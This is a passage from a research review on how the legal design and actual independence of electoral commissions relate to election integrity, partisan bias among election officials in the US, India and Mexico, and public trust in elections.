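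More detailed data might give a different answer. Van Ham and Garnett suspect that much of the disagreement between studies arises because the three crude categories ignore how a country appoints its commissioners, who controls the budget and what powers the commission has. In 2016 and 2017 they surveyed more than 50 electoral management bodies about these features and used the answers to build a finer typology. James and Garnett say the resulting line of work, published as a journal article in 2019, identifies how legal structure appears to shape actual independence. In *Who runs elections and how can they be improved?* (2019), James, Loeber and colleagues similarly summarise their research on election management as showing that organisational independence matters for well-run elections.

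Countries with the same label can differ on each of these features. For example, the Electoral Integrity Project's *Electoral Management Survey Europe Report* (2020) found that appointments were usually based on professional qualifications (for 18 chairs and 16 boards), but that a considerable share of the bodies had their own unusual procedures. A classification with only three categories leaves out such differences between countries in the same category.

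Nascimento (2026), in *Do Formal rules matter?*, uses this more detailed kind of data to test whether legal rules affect commissions' actual independence, and whether that independence in turn affects election integrity. The data cover 157 observations of national elections and combine a survey of commissions' legal design, V-Dem's autonomy rating, and the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey. In the first step, commissions that parties formally supervise scored 0.40 lower on V-Dem's scale of actual independence, while those whose chairs have secure tenure scored 0.20 higher. Bodies under government control scored 0.50 higher. This surprising result may reflect which countries have such bodies, although the regression controls for income and the level of democracy.

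The second step is much less convincing. Nascimento writes that each additional point of actual independence is associated with 6.04 more points of integrity on a 100-point scale. That number does not appear in the results table, where each row label seems to be one row too high. Actual independence is the dependent variable in the first regression, so its row should be blank there, but the blank row is labeled government control. If the labels are shifted, the estimated effect of actual independence on integrity is −2.3 and is not statistically significant.

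This result probably arises because the regression also controls for V-Dem's index of electoral democracy, which includes the commission's autonomy as a component. Holding that index constant removes much of the variation that Nascimento wants to study. The same overlap inflates the fit of the first step, which explains 84 per cent of the variation in actual independence partly with an index that includes it. The finding on party supervision deserves a proper test, but this study shouldn't count as evidence for the whole chain.

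### When different people rate the commission and the election

Most of the evidence that actual independence matters comes from experts' opinions, and often the same experts rate both the commission and the election. The problem is especially serious in van Ham and Lindberg's data, because their measure of integrity and V-Dem's autonomy scale both depend on whether abuses affected the outcome.

Birch and van Ham reduce the problem by asking experts about specific abuses, but an expert's general opinion of a country can still affect every answer. In defence of the ratings, van Ham and Lindberg note that V-Dem's election scores correlate at 0.9 with those of Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights, and that a study of expert ratings found very little systematic bias. These are good reasons to believe the experts about which elections were bad, but they don't help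 much to explain why those elections were bad.

A better check is to take the two ratings from different sources, as James and Garnett did. They measured the performance of election authorities with the Perceptions of Electoral Integrity survey, using 4,591 expert assessments of 480 elections in 169 countries between July 2012 and the end of 2021. They combined answers to eight questions, such as whether elections were well managed and whether officials were fair, into an index from 0 to 1 and averaged it by country. Their measures of actual independence and capacity came from V-Dem. The table gives results from their fullest regression, which covers 156 countries and controls for income, level of democracy and general government effectiveness.

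| Difference between countries | Difference in the performance index | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| One point more actual independence | +0.06 | Yes |
| One point more capacity | +0.05 | Yes |
| One point better control of corruption | +0.05 | Yes |
| One point more political polarisation | −0.01 | Yes |
| Independent model instead of governmental | +0.01 | No |
| Mixed model instead of governmental | −0.02 | No |

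James and Garnett's near-zero figures for the legal models come from a regression that also includes each commission's actual independence, so they show only that the legal model adds nothing once actual independence is accounted for. If the law works by making commissions independent in practice, this regression would hide the benefit. Langford and colleagues' correlation of 0.08 suggests that little is hidden, but it is a raw correlation and is subject to the selection problem.

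Actual independence is still associated with performance even though the two ratings come from different surveys. The association is partly true by definition, because one of the eight performance questions asks whether the election authorities were impartial, and V-Dem's autonomy question asks nearly the same thing. James and Garnett also acknowledge that they assume the direction of causation, reasoning that capacity, autonomy, corruption and polarisation develop slowly, while performance is specific to each election.

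That assumption is shakiest for polarisation, which is the study's new contribution. James and Garnett argue that where supporters of rival parties see each other as enemies, parties are more willing to cheat, losers are quicker to attack the commission, and threats drive away experienced staff. In the United States, for example, extremist supporters of Donald Trump threatened election officials during the 2020 presidential election. But bad elections may also polarise people. In *Challenges of Electoral Integrity in an Era of Overlapping Crises*, Higashijima, Loeber and colleagues describe research by Hatice Mete-Dokucu on 160 elections in 48 countries between 1996 and 2020. She compared how much voters liked or disliked each party with International IDEA's scores for election integrity, and found that manipulation was associated with greater hostility between rival parties' supporters,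 especially among people who voted for the winner. James and Garnett, who co-wrote this later paper, accept in it that the effect runs in both directions. The estimated effect of polarisation on performance is small in any case.

Langford and colleagues used NELDA, a dataset on national elections, which records whether there was widespread concern that an election would not be free and fair. Constitutional provisions for independent oversight made no significant difference to whether there was such concern. Each extra point of actual independence, on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 4, cut the odds of widespread concern by about 46 per cent, which would lower a 50 per cent chance to about 35 per cent. The result holds for 1,545 elections and did not differ significantly between democracies and other states.

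Capacity showed a different pattern, with an extra point cutting the odds of widespread concern by about 47 per cent in democracies but by only about 15 per cent elsewhere. One explanation is that many complaints in a democracy come from mistakes and shortages, which money and staff can fix, whereas an authoritarian government can give a commission plenty of both and still tell it what to announce. Richer countries also tend to have more capable commissions, so a poor country would have to find the money to build capacity before it could copy this result.

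The relationship between actual independence and election violence depends on the regime. An extra point of independence is associated with about 40 per cent lower odds of widespread election violence in democracies, but about 22 per cent higher odds in non-democracies. A commission with some real freedom may make an authoritarian election worth fighting over. Governments may also concede some freedom to the commission when the opposition is already protesting.

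### Can courts, news media and civic groups make up for a weak commission?

Birch and Van Ham were mainly interested in outside checks. They argue that a government that controls the commission may still have to worry about a judge who can overturn its decisions, a radio station that reports them, or a civic group that sends people to watch the polls. To test this, they took ratings of courts, media and freedom of association from a human rights dataset separate from V-Dem's expert ratings, and asked whether each check matters more when the commission is less independent.

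Independent courts, freedom for civil society and free media were all more strongly linked to cleaner elections where the commission had less actual independence. The link with courts was no longer significant once commissions reached about 2 on the scale from 0 to 4. Freedom for civil society followed the same pattern with a somewhat weaker effect, while the link with free media remained significant up to about 3. These estimates don't depend on a handful of odd cases, since 34 per cent of the elections had commissions that scored below 2, and 57 per cent had commissions that scored below 3.

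Simple counts support the idea that independence improves elections. Experts rated 19 per cent of the elections run by clearly biased commissions as free and fair, so clean elections without an independent commission are possible but unusual.

Birch and Van Ham tried several ways of upsetting their results, and the three checks did not hold up equally well:

- Full and partial freedom: when they separated these, partly independent courts and partly free civil society did not significantly help. Partly free media still did.
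- V-Dem's measures: when they used these in place of the human rights dataset, the substitution effect for civil society was no longer significant.
- Earlier elections: when they added elections from the 1970s and 1980s, the effect for civil society again disappeared.
- Influence of single countries: when they recalculated the margins of error to allow for this, the effect for courts weakened but was still significant.
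- Old democracies: when they left out Western liberal democracies, the results did not change.

The evidence is therefore best for news media, fairly good for courts and poor for civil society.

The pattern could also arise if impartial commissions don't substitute for a free press. Countries with impartial commissions tend to score close to the maximum of 4, so a free press can do little to raise their scores. In a regression, this ceiling looks much like substitution, and Birch and Van Ham's estimates can't fully separate the two explanations.

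If the substitution is real, it works in both directions, so an independent commission does the most good in countries with few other checks. Birch and Van Ham don't stress this implication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of actual independence adds 0.5 to integrity where the press is censored, and that a free press adds 0.9 where the commission has no independence. Suppose also that a free press adds 0.3 less for each point of independence. A free press then adds 0.9 when the commission scores 0 and nothing when it scores 3. By the same arithmetic, a point of independence adds 0.5 under censorship but only 0.2 with a free press. Countries with few other checks are also the ones where it is hardest to keep a commission independent.

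Countries with more independent judges usually have commissions that are more independent in practice. Langford and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between the two. Countries where strong courts make up for a weak commission are exceptions. Birch and Van Ham describe three African cases where some outside check seems to have made up for a weak commission, and in The Gambia that check was the courts.

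In Madagascar, the news media made up for an electoral commission with little independence. V-Dem's experts rated the commission's independence below 1.3 throughout the period from 1990 to 2009, yet seven elections in those years scored above 2 for integrity. Birch and Van Ham credit private radio stations, which the opposition began using in 1991, along with newspapers and church groups. Their list of seven does not include the presidential election of 2001, when both candidates refused to give way and the incumbent, Didier Ratsiraka, fled abroad after months of protests and violence. They count the media's part in making him accept defeat as a success, and in a sense it was, but a trusted commission might have settled the dispute much sooner.

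Guinea-Bissau had weak courts and a partisan commission, but its elections still averaged 2.43 on Birch and Van Ham's measure. Before the 2005 election, a coalition of about 40 civic groups promoted a peaceful vote and observed it informally, because the law made no provision for domestic observers. The country also had coups in 1998, 2003 and 2012. That measure covers vote buying, violence and fraud at elections, but not whether the winner is allowed to govern afterwards.

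Birch and Van Ham argue that aid programmes may achieve little if they concentrate on the commission and ignore judges, journalists and civic groups. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *When to Engage with an Electoral Management Body* (2025) likewise warns that commissions cannot deliver integrity "single-handedly". Where a ruling party already controls the commission, training its staff may only help it serve that party more efficiently, and funding independent radio might do more good.

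But an outside check can substitute for an independent commission only while the government leaves it alone. Harvey's work on courts suggests that governments tolerate independent judges while elections are safe and put pressure on them when the race becomes close. A ruling party that has taken over its commission has already shown it is willing to interfere, and it may well be able to do the same to a court or a broadcaster. Madagascar's judges came under increasing political control in the years when its radio stations were free.

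## Studies inside single countries: do election officials favour their own side?

Birch and Van Ham compare each country with itself over time, so they cannot fully separate the effect of a freer commission from the effects of other reforms made in the same years. Comparisons inside one country largely avoid this problem. Neighbouring counties or polling stations vote under much the same laws, courts and national news, but have different officials in charge. If their votes also differ, and nothing else about the places does, the official is the likely cause. Researchers can also measure outcomes with official vote counts instead of experts' opinions.

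Favouritism is hard to measure because officials do not end up in places by chance. Republican counties tend to elect Republican officials, and a government may send loyal staff where they are most useful to it. Researchers therefore need settings in which chance decides who is in charge, such as very close elections or lotteries.

### American clerks who narrowly won

Green (2023) writes in *Adversarial Election Administration* that partisans have by design always had central roles at every level of American election administration, whereas virtually every other developed democracy requires nonpartisan administration. In 21 states, a county's only or main election administrator is elected under a party label. These officials have different titles but are all referred to here as clerks. Many clerks register voters, choose polling places, buy voting machines and run early voting. Their powers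 vary by state, from complete control of registration in Nevada to no role in it in Alabama.

For *How Partisan Is Local Election Administration?* (2024), Ferrer, Geyn and Thompson collected the results of 5,880 clerk elections held in 1,313 counties between 1998 and 2018. They asked whether a party's presidential candidate did better where that party's clerk ran the election.

Their method, regression discontinuity, relies on close races. Suppose that in 100 counties the Democratic candidate for clerk won with 50.5 per cent of the vote, and in another 100 the Republican did. A few dozen votes would have changed the winner, so the two groups of counties should be alike on average in income, party loyalty and everything else. If the Democratic presidential candidate then does better in the first group, the clerks are the reason. Real data contain too few races that close, so the researchers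 include races with wider margins, fit a line to the presidential results on each side of 50 per cent, and measure any jump between the lines at that point.

Ferrer and colleagues first predicted each county's presidential vote from its previous one, allowing for the state and the year, then compared only the differences between the actual and predicted votes. This makes small effects easier to detect, because most of the variation between counties carries over from earlier elections and can be predicted. They also checked that the two groups were similar before the clerk took office, including in turnout and presidential vote.

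The table gives their four estimates, in percentage points of the Democratic presidential vote. Each interval is the estimate plus or minus about two published standard errors. The last column is the smallest effect the method would detect four times out of five.

| Clerk races included | Number | Effect of a Democratic clerk | Approximate 95% interval | Smallest detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
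| Winner had under 54% | 195 | −1.1 | −2.9 to +0.7 | 2.3 |
| Winner had under 58% | 383 | +0.3 | −0.9 to +1.5 | 1.6 |
| Winner had under 59%, closest races weighted most (main estimate) | 408 | 0.0 | −1.4 to +1.4 | 1.7 |
| Winner had under 66% | 696 | 0.0 | −1.0 to +1.0 | 1.2 |

Each effect is the full difference between having a Democratic clerk and having a Republican one. If clerks of both parties cheated equally for their own side, each party's clerks would account for half of that difference. The main estimate is therefore consistent with a typical clerk adding at most about 0.7 points to their party's share.

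Turnout did not differ either. The estimated effect of a Democratic clerk was about 0.1 percentage points, and it was just as small in Republican-majority counties, where a Democratic clerk might want fewer people to vote. Clerks of the two parties in comparable counties also provided similar numbers of polling places, rejected provisional ballots at similar rates and removed similar shares of voters from the roll. The result held in every presidential election from 2004 to 2020, and in the 14 states where one partisan official handles virtually all election duties.

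These findings seem to conflict with expert opinion. In a survey of election experts on whether officials were impartial, the United States ranked 31st out of 34 OECD countries, ahead of only Hungary, Mexico and Turkey. The experts may have been thinking of state officials or state laws. They may also have marked the country down because its system looks partisan, which would support the worry that ratings of election bodies partly reflect how the institutions look on paper.

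Ferrer and colleagues were less able to explain why clerks don't favour their party. If fear of losing the next election restrained them, they should favour their party more once they can't run again. Indiana limits clerks to two consecutive terms, and they gave their party no more help in the second term than in the first. But that test has only 75 observations and could easily miss an effect of two points. Clerks may also see no point in cheating when one county cannot swing a state. Ferrer and colleagues found no favouritism in competitive states or large counties either, which counts against this explanation.

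Ferrer and colleagues lean towards two other explanations. The first is that clerks of the two parties agree with each other about election policy more than ordinary Democrats and Republicans do, as surveys show, although they still disagree about voter identification. The second is that a clerk's lawful choices may hardly affect the result, because a voter whose polling place closes often finds another way to vote. They acknowledge that the second explanation is hard to test, since clerks who know they can't change the outcome may never try. The first could stop being true if a more polarised generation of clerks takes over.

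An average can also hide a few bad cases. If one clerk in 50 added ten points to their party's share and the rest were honest, the average effect would be 0.2 points, far below what this method can detect. Such clerks may exist. In 2018 a lawsuit accused the auditor who ran elections in Whitman County, Washington, of partisan efforts to alter election outcomes, among other things.

The study also does not show that electing clerks is a good idea. It compares Democrats with Republicans who won the job in the same way, so it cannot detect faults that both share. In *Selection Method, Partisanship, and the Administration of Elections*, Burden, Canon and colleagues (2013) compared elected with appointed officials in Wisconsin, which has both. They used a natural experiment in how officials got the job, along with a survey of 1,200 of them, interviews, census data and the 2008 presidential returns.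 They argue that the way officials get the job shapes their preferences and incentives, and in the end their policies. They found that the two groups did express different attitudes. So how officials are chosen may matter even where their party does not, although a difference in survey attitudes does not show an effect on the vote.

### Polling officers assigned by lottery in Bihar

In India, schoolteachers and office clerks who work for the state run the polling stations. In Bihar, a poor northern state of about 100 million people, armed men or local bosses used to take over whole stations on polling day, a practice called booth capturing. Since 2004, one remedy has been to keep anyone from knowing in advance which officers will work at which station. A computer program draws teams at random from the pool of state employees while observers from the national commission watch, and a second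 draw the day before the teams leave assigns each team to a station.

*Enfranchising Your Own?* (Neggers 2018) uses this lottery as a natural experiment, covering about 5,500 polling stations in two districts of Bihar at the 2014 national election. Politics in Bihar follows religion and caste. Muslims and Yadavs, a large lower-caste Hindu group, are the core of a coalition led by the Rashtriya Janata Dal (RJD), while upper-caste Hindus mostly support the coalition of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). Neggers inferred the officers' groups from their names. About a third of the teams had at least one Muslim or Yadav member, and no team was made up entirely of Muslims and Yadavs.

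Having one such officer at a station moved the margin between the coalitions by 2.5 percentage points towards the RJD, according to Neggers's summary of the published figures in *How Does Polling Officer Identity Affect Election Outcomes?* The RJD coalition's votes rose by 4.9 per cent and the BJP coalition's fell by 4.2 per cent, while total turnout did not change. Officers were assigned by lottery, so differences between neighbourhoods cannot explain the shift.

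Officers have discretion when they check voters' identity. The first officer at the table compares each person with the voter roll. A government voter card is enough to prove identity, but eleven other kinds of document are also acceptable, and many voters do not know the rules for them. Voters without a card therefore depend on the officer's judgement. Neggers tested that judgement by reading officers a description of a person trying to vote, changing only the name. Officers were 10 percentage points more likely to think the person would get to vote if the name came from their own group.

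Voters' accounts of polling day fit this. Where no Muslim or Yadav sat on the team, voters from the other groups who had no card were more likely to get to vote than similar voters at mixed stations. The team's make-up made no difference for voters with a card. The shift in votes was also concentrated in areas where fewer people had cards. In a working-paper version, Neggers (2017) estimated that each additional percentage point of card coverage reduced the effect of a mixed team by about half a point. Card coverage was not random, so places with few cards may differ in other ways, but the voters' accounts support the same conclusion.

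The American Economic Association's *Bias at the polls* (2018) points out that the unfairness may have come from majority officers being lenient with their own group or from minority officers being strict. In the working paper, people without cards at mixed stations were about 13 percentage points less likely to get to vote than people with cards, and the gap was the same for both groups. Mixed teams therefore seem to have treated the groups more alike, as impartiality requires, but they may have done so by turning away more eligible citizens. Neggers does not claim to know whether diversity made the stations more impartial.

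The identity check also explains only part of the shift. If mixed teams admitted fewer majority voters without cards, the BJP coalition would lose votes, but the RJD coalition would not gain any. Some officers may also have influenced how people voted. To let voters report this without accusing an officer, Neggers read them a list of events and asked only how many had happened at their station. By comparing answers to lists with and without a sensitive item, he estimated that 14 per cent of voters thought officers had tried to influence the voting, and 23 per cent thought officers had treated people differently because of religion or caste.

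A 2.5-point change in the margin is enough to decide some seats. According to the American Economic Association's summary, about 7 per cent of recent national and state races in Bihar would have gone the other way if every station had included a minority officer. That figure extrapolates from two districts to the whole state, so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

### Mexican councillors and the parties that sponsored them

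Researchers cannot randomly assign members to a national commission, but they can study how members vote. Mexico's ruling party gave up unilateral control of the Federal Electoral Institute (IFE) in 1994, but the interior minister chaired its council until a 1996 reform made the institute independent of the government. Congress selected supposedly nonpartisan experts for the reformed institute's council. Many people credited the council's neutrality for the clean elections that ended one-party rule.

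Estévez, Magar and Rosas (2008), in *Partisanship in non-partisan electoral agencies and democratic compliance*, examined the council's recorded votes and concluded instead that the experts behaved as "party watchdogs" who represented the interests of the parties that had sponsored them. In slides for a 2012 talk, *Preferencias en regulación electoral*, they argue that the council could still be impartial as a whole because its partial members balanced one another. They hold that this balance is why the parties trusted the council.

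For example, in a hypothetical council of seven, party A sponsored three members, party B three and party C one. When the council votes on whether to fine party A for overspending, A's three members vote against and B's three vote in favour, so the decision falls to C's member, who has no stake and may look at the evidence. The same happens when B is accused. Only C's member is impartial, but the council's decisions are roughly what an impartial body would make. If A had a fourth member, it would never be fined. The arrangement also fails when A and B want the same thing, for instance when both have taken illegal donations and neither wants an investigation.

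In the essay *IFE*, Estévez and colleagues describe other ways the three big parties could block or offset decisions they disliked. This makes the council look more like an ongoing negotiation than a panel of judges.

A councillor can vote with the party that sponsored them out of conviction, because parties naturally sponsor people who already agree with them. The distinction between conviction and loyalty matters for capture, and votes over a longer period help to reveal it, since only a loyalist will follow the party when its interests change. Magar, Rosas and Estévez (2022) used a statistical model that places each councillor on a scale according to who votes with whom, and lets the positions move over time. They describe the results as "generally, but not entirely" consistent with the watchdog interpretation. Unanimous votes provide no information for this method, though they may include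 the council's most neutral work.

Balance depends on who controls the appointments. In April 2026 the lower house approved three new members of the IFE's successor, the National Electoral Institute, by 334 votes to 127. The ruling party, Morena, led the majority, which passed the legally required two-thirds threshold (Rio Times, 2026). The new members serve until 2035. A two-thirds rule produces balance only while no coalition has two-thirds of the seats, as Hungary's experience also shows. It is not clear from the vote whether the new members will act as watchdogs for one side.

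### Why bias appears in some places and not others

The Indian and American results differ less than they seem to, because Neggers measured the margin between two coalitions, while Ferrer and colleagues measured one party's share. Moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other changes the share by one point and the margin by two, so the Bihar effect equals only about 1.2 points of share. The main American estimate, with its interval of plus or minus 1.4, cannot rule out an effect of that size. The estimates from the narrowest and widest sets of races do rule it out, but the first is the noisiest of the four and the second does so only narrowly. The results are better evidence that American clerks have no large effect than that they are more honest than Indian polling officers.

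Even so, the settings differ in ways that would lead one to expect different results.

| | American clerks | Bihar polling officers | Mexican councillors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main discretion | Where and when people can vote, within state law | Whether this person can vote, now | How to apply electoral law to the parties |
| Who can see the decision | Voters, parties, newspapers and courts | The other officers at the table | The public and every party |
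| What could restrain bias | Litigation, rules on the job, shared professional views | A colleague from another group, a voter card | Colleagues whom rival parties sponsored |
| Result | No detectable advantage | Votes shift with the team's make-up | Members partial, council balanced for a time |

Discretion is the explanation with the best evidence, because Neggers could compare places and voters for which officers had more or less of it. When a voter has a valid identity card, the officer has little to decide, and the officer's group stops mattering. American clerks have plenty of discretion, but they use it on decisions that affect both parties' supporters, such as closing a polling place, whereas an officer at a desk can refuse a particular voter.

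Oversight probably matters too, though none of the studies isolates its effect. A clerk chooses polling places in public and well before the vote, and most of the 21 states require poll workers from both parties. In Bihar, nobody outside the room sees why an officer turned someone away, and only a colleague can object. Officers on nearby teams also affected one another. In the working paper, a mixed team at a neighbouring station moved the margin by about as much as a mixed team at the station itself.

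Ukraine's polling commissions included party representatives but still produced bias. Ferrer and colleagues cite Herron (2020), who found that a party's control of an election committee raised its vote by a few percentage points. The bias there seems to depend on one party having control, since a committee that no party dominates would work more like the Mexican council. High stakes alone do not seem to produce bias, at least among clerks. American presidential elections matter a great deal to the parties, but clerks in competitive states helped their side no more than clerks elsewhere did.

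### What these designs miss about national capture

The American and Indian studies each compare places under the same national or state authorities, so anything those authorities do everywhere cancels out. If a national commission removed 5 per cent of opposition supporters from the roll in every district of Bihar, polling stations with and without a Muslim or Yadav officer would lose the same share of votes, and the gap between them would barely change. The study would still show a modest effect of officers' identity, even if the removals had changed who won.

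India's commission adopted the lottery to weaken the parties, but a captured commission could drop it or choose which names go into the computer. Researchers would then lose the experiment just when there was more favouritism to find.

Ferrer and colleagues note that their American results cover county officials in past elections, and that state officials or future county officials might be able to help their party. The results also don't show what happens when a legislature changes who appoints a state election board, as North Carolina's did. Nor would the study detect the effect of a biased state law that clerks apply faithfully, because clerks of both parties have to apply it.

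The Mexican research comes closest to studying capture at the national level, since it covers the people at the top of a national body. But it covers only their recorded votes, so it would miss a complaint against the ruling party that staff shelved or the chair kept off the council's agenda.

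## Surveys of public trust in commissions and elections

The evidence so far concerns whether elections were fair, whereas opinion surveys measure whether people believe they were. Many voters may think a correctly counted election was stolen or a rigged one was sound. Lara Otaola (2014), in *Perception is key in explaining when election results are, and aren't, accepted*, quotes the election expert Johann Kriegler's remark that elections are about people, perceptions and beliefs, and not about mathematics or law.

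Public beliefs about commissions and elections matter because losers act on them. In Chernykh and Svolik's model, even an accurate commission does not prevent confrontation if nobody believes it. Political scientists use the term "losers' consent" for the willingness of defeated parties and their voters to accept a result and wait for the next election.

### Fair elections that losers reject

Lara Otaola (2018), in *When, where and under what conditions are election results accepted*, found that losers accepted results only when the election was free and fair, the parties supported the electoral institutions, and the results were transparent. Lago and Martinez i Coma (2016), in *Challenge or Consent*, studied 66 countries and also found that losers were more likely to consent when the election was free and fair. Birch (2010) studied 31 elections between 1996 and 2002 and found that people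 were more likely to vote if they thought the election was fair.

Tarouco (2024), in *Defying Electoral Governance*, tested the link between distrust and protest using 284 elections in 18 Latin American countries since their return to democracy. Riots or protests followed 24.5 per cent of the elections that had raised significant concerns about fairness beforehand, but only 7 per cent of the others. The link held after she controlled for the level of democracy, economic crises and the presence of foreign observers. She measured distrust from the NELDA researchers' judgement of such concerns, not from a survey of citizens.

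Tarouco also found such concerns before 24 per cent of elections run by commissions with party-appointed members, against 7 per cent where non-partisans were fully in charge. She concludes that party-run commissions lead to protest only by creating distrust. Her estimates support a weaker claim, because the effect through distrust is about two extra protests per hundred elections and the total effect of party-run commissions on protests is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. When she tested whether losers accepted the result, the estimated direct effect was about twice as large as the effect through distrust, although the direct effect could also be zero.

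Some of the distrust was deserved. The Dominican Republic and Mexico account for 12 of the 28 elections followed by protests, and one of the Mexican cases is the stolen presidential election of 1988. Tarouco argues that the accuracy of the suspicion doesn't matter for her purposes, because a losing party only needs to know that the public will believe its complaint. That is reasonable for predicting protests, but a government that wants fewer of them needs to know whether to fix the count or explain it better.

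### Does formal independence win people's trust?

Birch (2008), in *Electoral institutions and popular confidence in electoral processes*, used voter surveys from 28 elections, collected by the Comparative Study of Electoral Systems, which asks voters in many countries the same questions. She expected institutions that level the playing field to raise confidence. Proportional representation and public funding of parties were associated with higher confidence, but formally independent commissions were associated with lower confidence.

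The reason may be the same selection problem that affects comparisons of election integrity. Voters who have just stopped trusting their interior ministry will not immediately trust the commission that replaces it. Few voters are likely to know their commission's legal status in any case.

Rosas (2010), in *Trust in elections and the institutional design of electoral authorities*, compared surveys of citizens and legislators across Latin America. Legislators had more confidence in elections where the commission's members were autonomous from politics, but the relationship was much weaker among citizens. By contrast, *Election Management Bodies and Public Confidence in Elections*, a paper from IFES, an American organisation that assists election officials abroad, used opinion data from 18 Latin American countries and found that citizens had more confidence in commissions that were non-partisan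 and independent.

The two results are compatible if IFES measured confidence in the commission and Rosas measured confidence in the election. A voter can think the commission is honest and still call the election unfair because one party owned the television stations.

There is also evidence that involving political parties in electoral commissions raises confidence in elections. Lara Otaola's article *To include or not to include* grades countries on a four-level scale by how much parties take part in appointing commission members, and compares this with confidence in elections among the region's legislators. Party involvement could raise confidence, but some forms helped more than others. Trelles draws a similar conclusion in *Why Elections Need Parties* from fieldwork in Latin America and Africa.

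Legislators' confidence in a commission may show that they like having influence rather than that the commission is fair, because they belong to the parties that would gain a say in it. Their confidence also depends on how their party is doing. Cruz and Dausgaard followed 8,141 Latin American legislators over time and found that their trust in elections fell when their party lost seats or was in opposition. A country's average therefore depends partly on who had won the last election before the survey.

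Neither partisan nor non-partisan commissions rank consistently higher in public trust. Galvan (2023), in *Citizen trust and electoral management bodies design in Latin America (2017-2020)*, used the regional Latinobarómetro survey and found the highest trust in Costa Rica, Uruguay and Colombia and the lowest in El Salvador, Paraguay and Honduras. According to Tarouco, Costa Rica put non-partisans in charge of its elections in 1953, while Uruguay has a partisan commission and no distrust. Paraguay removed parties from its commission in 1998 but still ranks near the bottom.

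### Actual independence and the free press

Kerr and Lührmann (2017), in *Public trust in elections*, used V-Dem's 0-to-4 rating of actual independence instead of the legal classification. They combined the World Values Survey and Afrobarometer to cover 59,904 people in 47 countries. Interviewers asked respondents how often votes are counted fairly in their country. The average answer was 2.8 on a scale from 1 ("not at all often") to 4 ("very often"). Germans gave the highest average, 3.82, and Nigerians the lowest, 2.08.

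Each extra point of actual independence was associated with 0.33 more points of trust. People who had voted for the winning side were 0.30 points more trusting than everyone else, nearly as large a difference. The estimate controls for national income, the electoral system, and respondents' education, poverty and media use.

Press freedom had the opposite effect. Kerr and Lührmann measured it by how many major outlets routinely criticise the government, on a scale from 0 to 3, and each extra point was associated with trust 0.43 points lower. Trust was about 0.8 points lower with the most critical press in their sample than with the least critical.

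One explanation for levels of public trust in elections is what citizens hear about them. Most people never see a count, so they rely on their own visit to the polling station and on the news. Where the press is free, journalists report problems such as missing ballot boxes and cover opposition complaints. Where the government controls the press, voters hear that everything went well. A free press can therefore lower trust by reporting real faults, and a controlled one can raise trust in a manipulated election.

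Kerr and Lührmann expected independence to matter less where the press is controlled, and ran a second model to test this. The table shows the average trust that model predicts, calculated from their published coefficients with every other variable set to its average.

| | Commission rated 1 for independence | Commission rated 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Least critical press in the sample | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Most critical press in the sample | 1.9 | 2.8 |

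A weak commission with an uncritical press gets about as much trust as a largely independent one with a critical press. For example, trust averaged 3.08 in Rwanda and 2.57 in Mexico, although Kerr and Lührmann cite Rwanda as a country where blatant manipulation of election administration caused no public outcry.

The evidence that trust is lower where the press is critical is stronger than the evidence that an uncritical press makes differences between commissions less visible. The interaction between press criticism and commission independence was not statistically significant. Kerr and Lührmann rely instead on predicted values, which show a clear difference in trust only where the commission has low or middling independence. Their data cover only one election per country, so they cannot show what happens when a country frees its press. Newspapers may also be more critical because the public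 is already angry.

Kerr and Lührmann acknowledge fear as a rival explanation. People in a repressive state may tell an interviewer that the count was fair because they don't know who will read the answer. In that case, high trust scores reflect caution rather than the influence of the controlled press. Both effects probably occur, and the data cannot separate them.

International IDEA's *What We Know About Disputed Elections* argues that people generally see openly controlled elections, such as the recent ones in Belarus and Russia, as shams. A government that wants to be believed may therefore have to leave some critical outlets alone. But research that Kerr and Lührmann cite found that Russians who approved of the regime's economic and political record also tended to praise the 2007 parliamentary election, despite egregious manipulation.

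A country that frees its commission and its press in the same year may see public trust fall even as its elections improve. Kerr and Lührmann call this a "paradox of media freedom" and worry that it adds to instability in countries between autocracy and established democracy. This does not mean that censorship helps, since a voter who distrusts a bad count because she read about it is better informed than one who trusts it because nobody was allowed to report the truth.

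### Being independent and appearing so

In Nigeria, the electoral commission's reputation recovered more slowly than its conduct. In March 2010, thousands of people marched in Abuja to demand the dismissal of Maurice Iwu, who had run the discredited 2007 elections. The government replaced him with Attahiru Jega, whom Nigerians widely regarded as politically independent, and V-Dem's experts recorded an improvement in the commission's autonomy. Yet Nigeria's trust score, the lowest of the 47, comes from a survey taken after the 2011 election, when Jega was already in charge. Halff's *Confidence in elections and the acceptance of results* quotes an international commission on elections as saying that reforming institutions is not enough, because citizens also have to be convinced that the changes are real.

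In democracies, public confidence in elections tends to be higher where elections are better, but the relationship is loose. In *Causes and Consequences of Confidence in Democratic Elections*, Donovan and Bowler (2026) compared 38 democracies using the World Values Survey of 2017 to 2022. Confidence correlated at 0.47 with experts' ratings of election integrity, which accounts for about a fifth of the variation between countries, and at 0.56 with a measure of clean government. These relationships weaken when researchers add the survey's non-democracies, as one would expect if controlled media and fear raise reported confidence there.

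The table gives the share of people who gave each answer in four of the countries. The last column is the experts' rating, out of 100.

| Country | Confident in elections | Say votes are counted fairly | Say officials are fair | Expert rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 76% | 95% | 95% | 84 |
| United States | 41% | 78% | 69% | 54 |
| Brazil | 27% | 46% | 49% | 70 |
| Mexico | 20% | 33% | 31% | 53 |

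Measured trust in elections depends heavily on the wording of the question. Only 41 per cent of Americans had confidence in elections, but 78 per cent thought votes were usually counted fairly. Most of those who lacked confidence were apparently thinking of something other than the count, such as money, since 65 per cent said that rich people often buy elections. People with little confidence in elections also tend to distrust banks, universities and the press, so a low score can reflect a general distrust of institutions. Questions about election officials measure trust in the commission more directly.

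India ranked third of the 38 countries surveyed for confidence in elections, behind Indonesia and Germany, although experts rate its elections far below Germany's. The ranking measures confidence in elections in general, not in the Election Commission of India, and does not reflect opinion since 2022.

Politicians can also reduce trust in elections without interfering with the commission. Donovan and Bowler describe studies of how Donald Trump's and Jair Bolsonaro's claims of fraud reduced confidence in American and Brazilian elections. Election officials have found it hard to restore trust through public messages. A large field experiment in Texas tested messages about election law and security on conservatives and found no effect on their confidence in the count or their beliefs about fraud.

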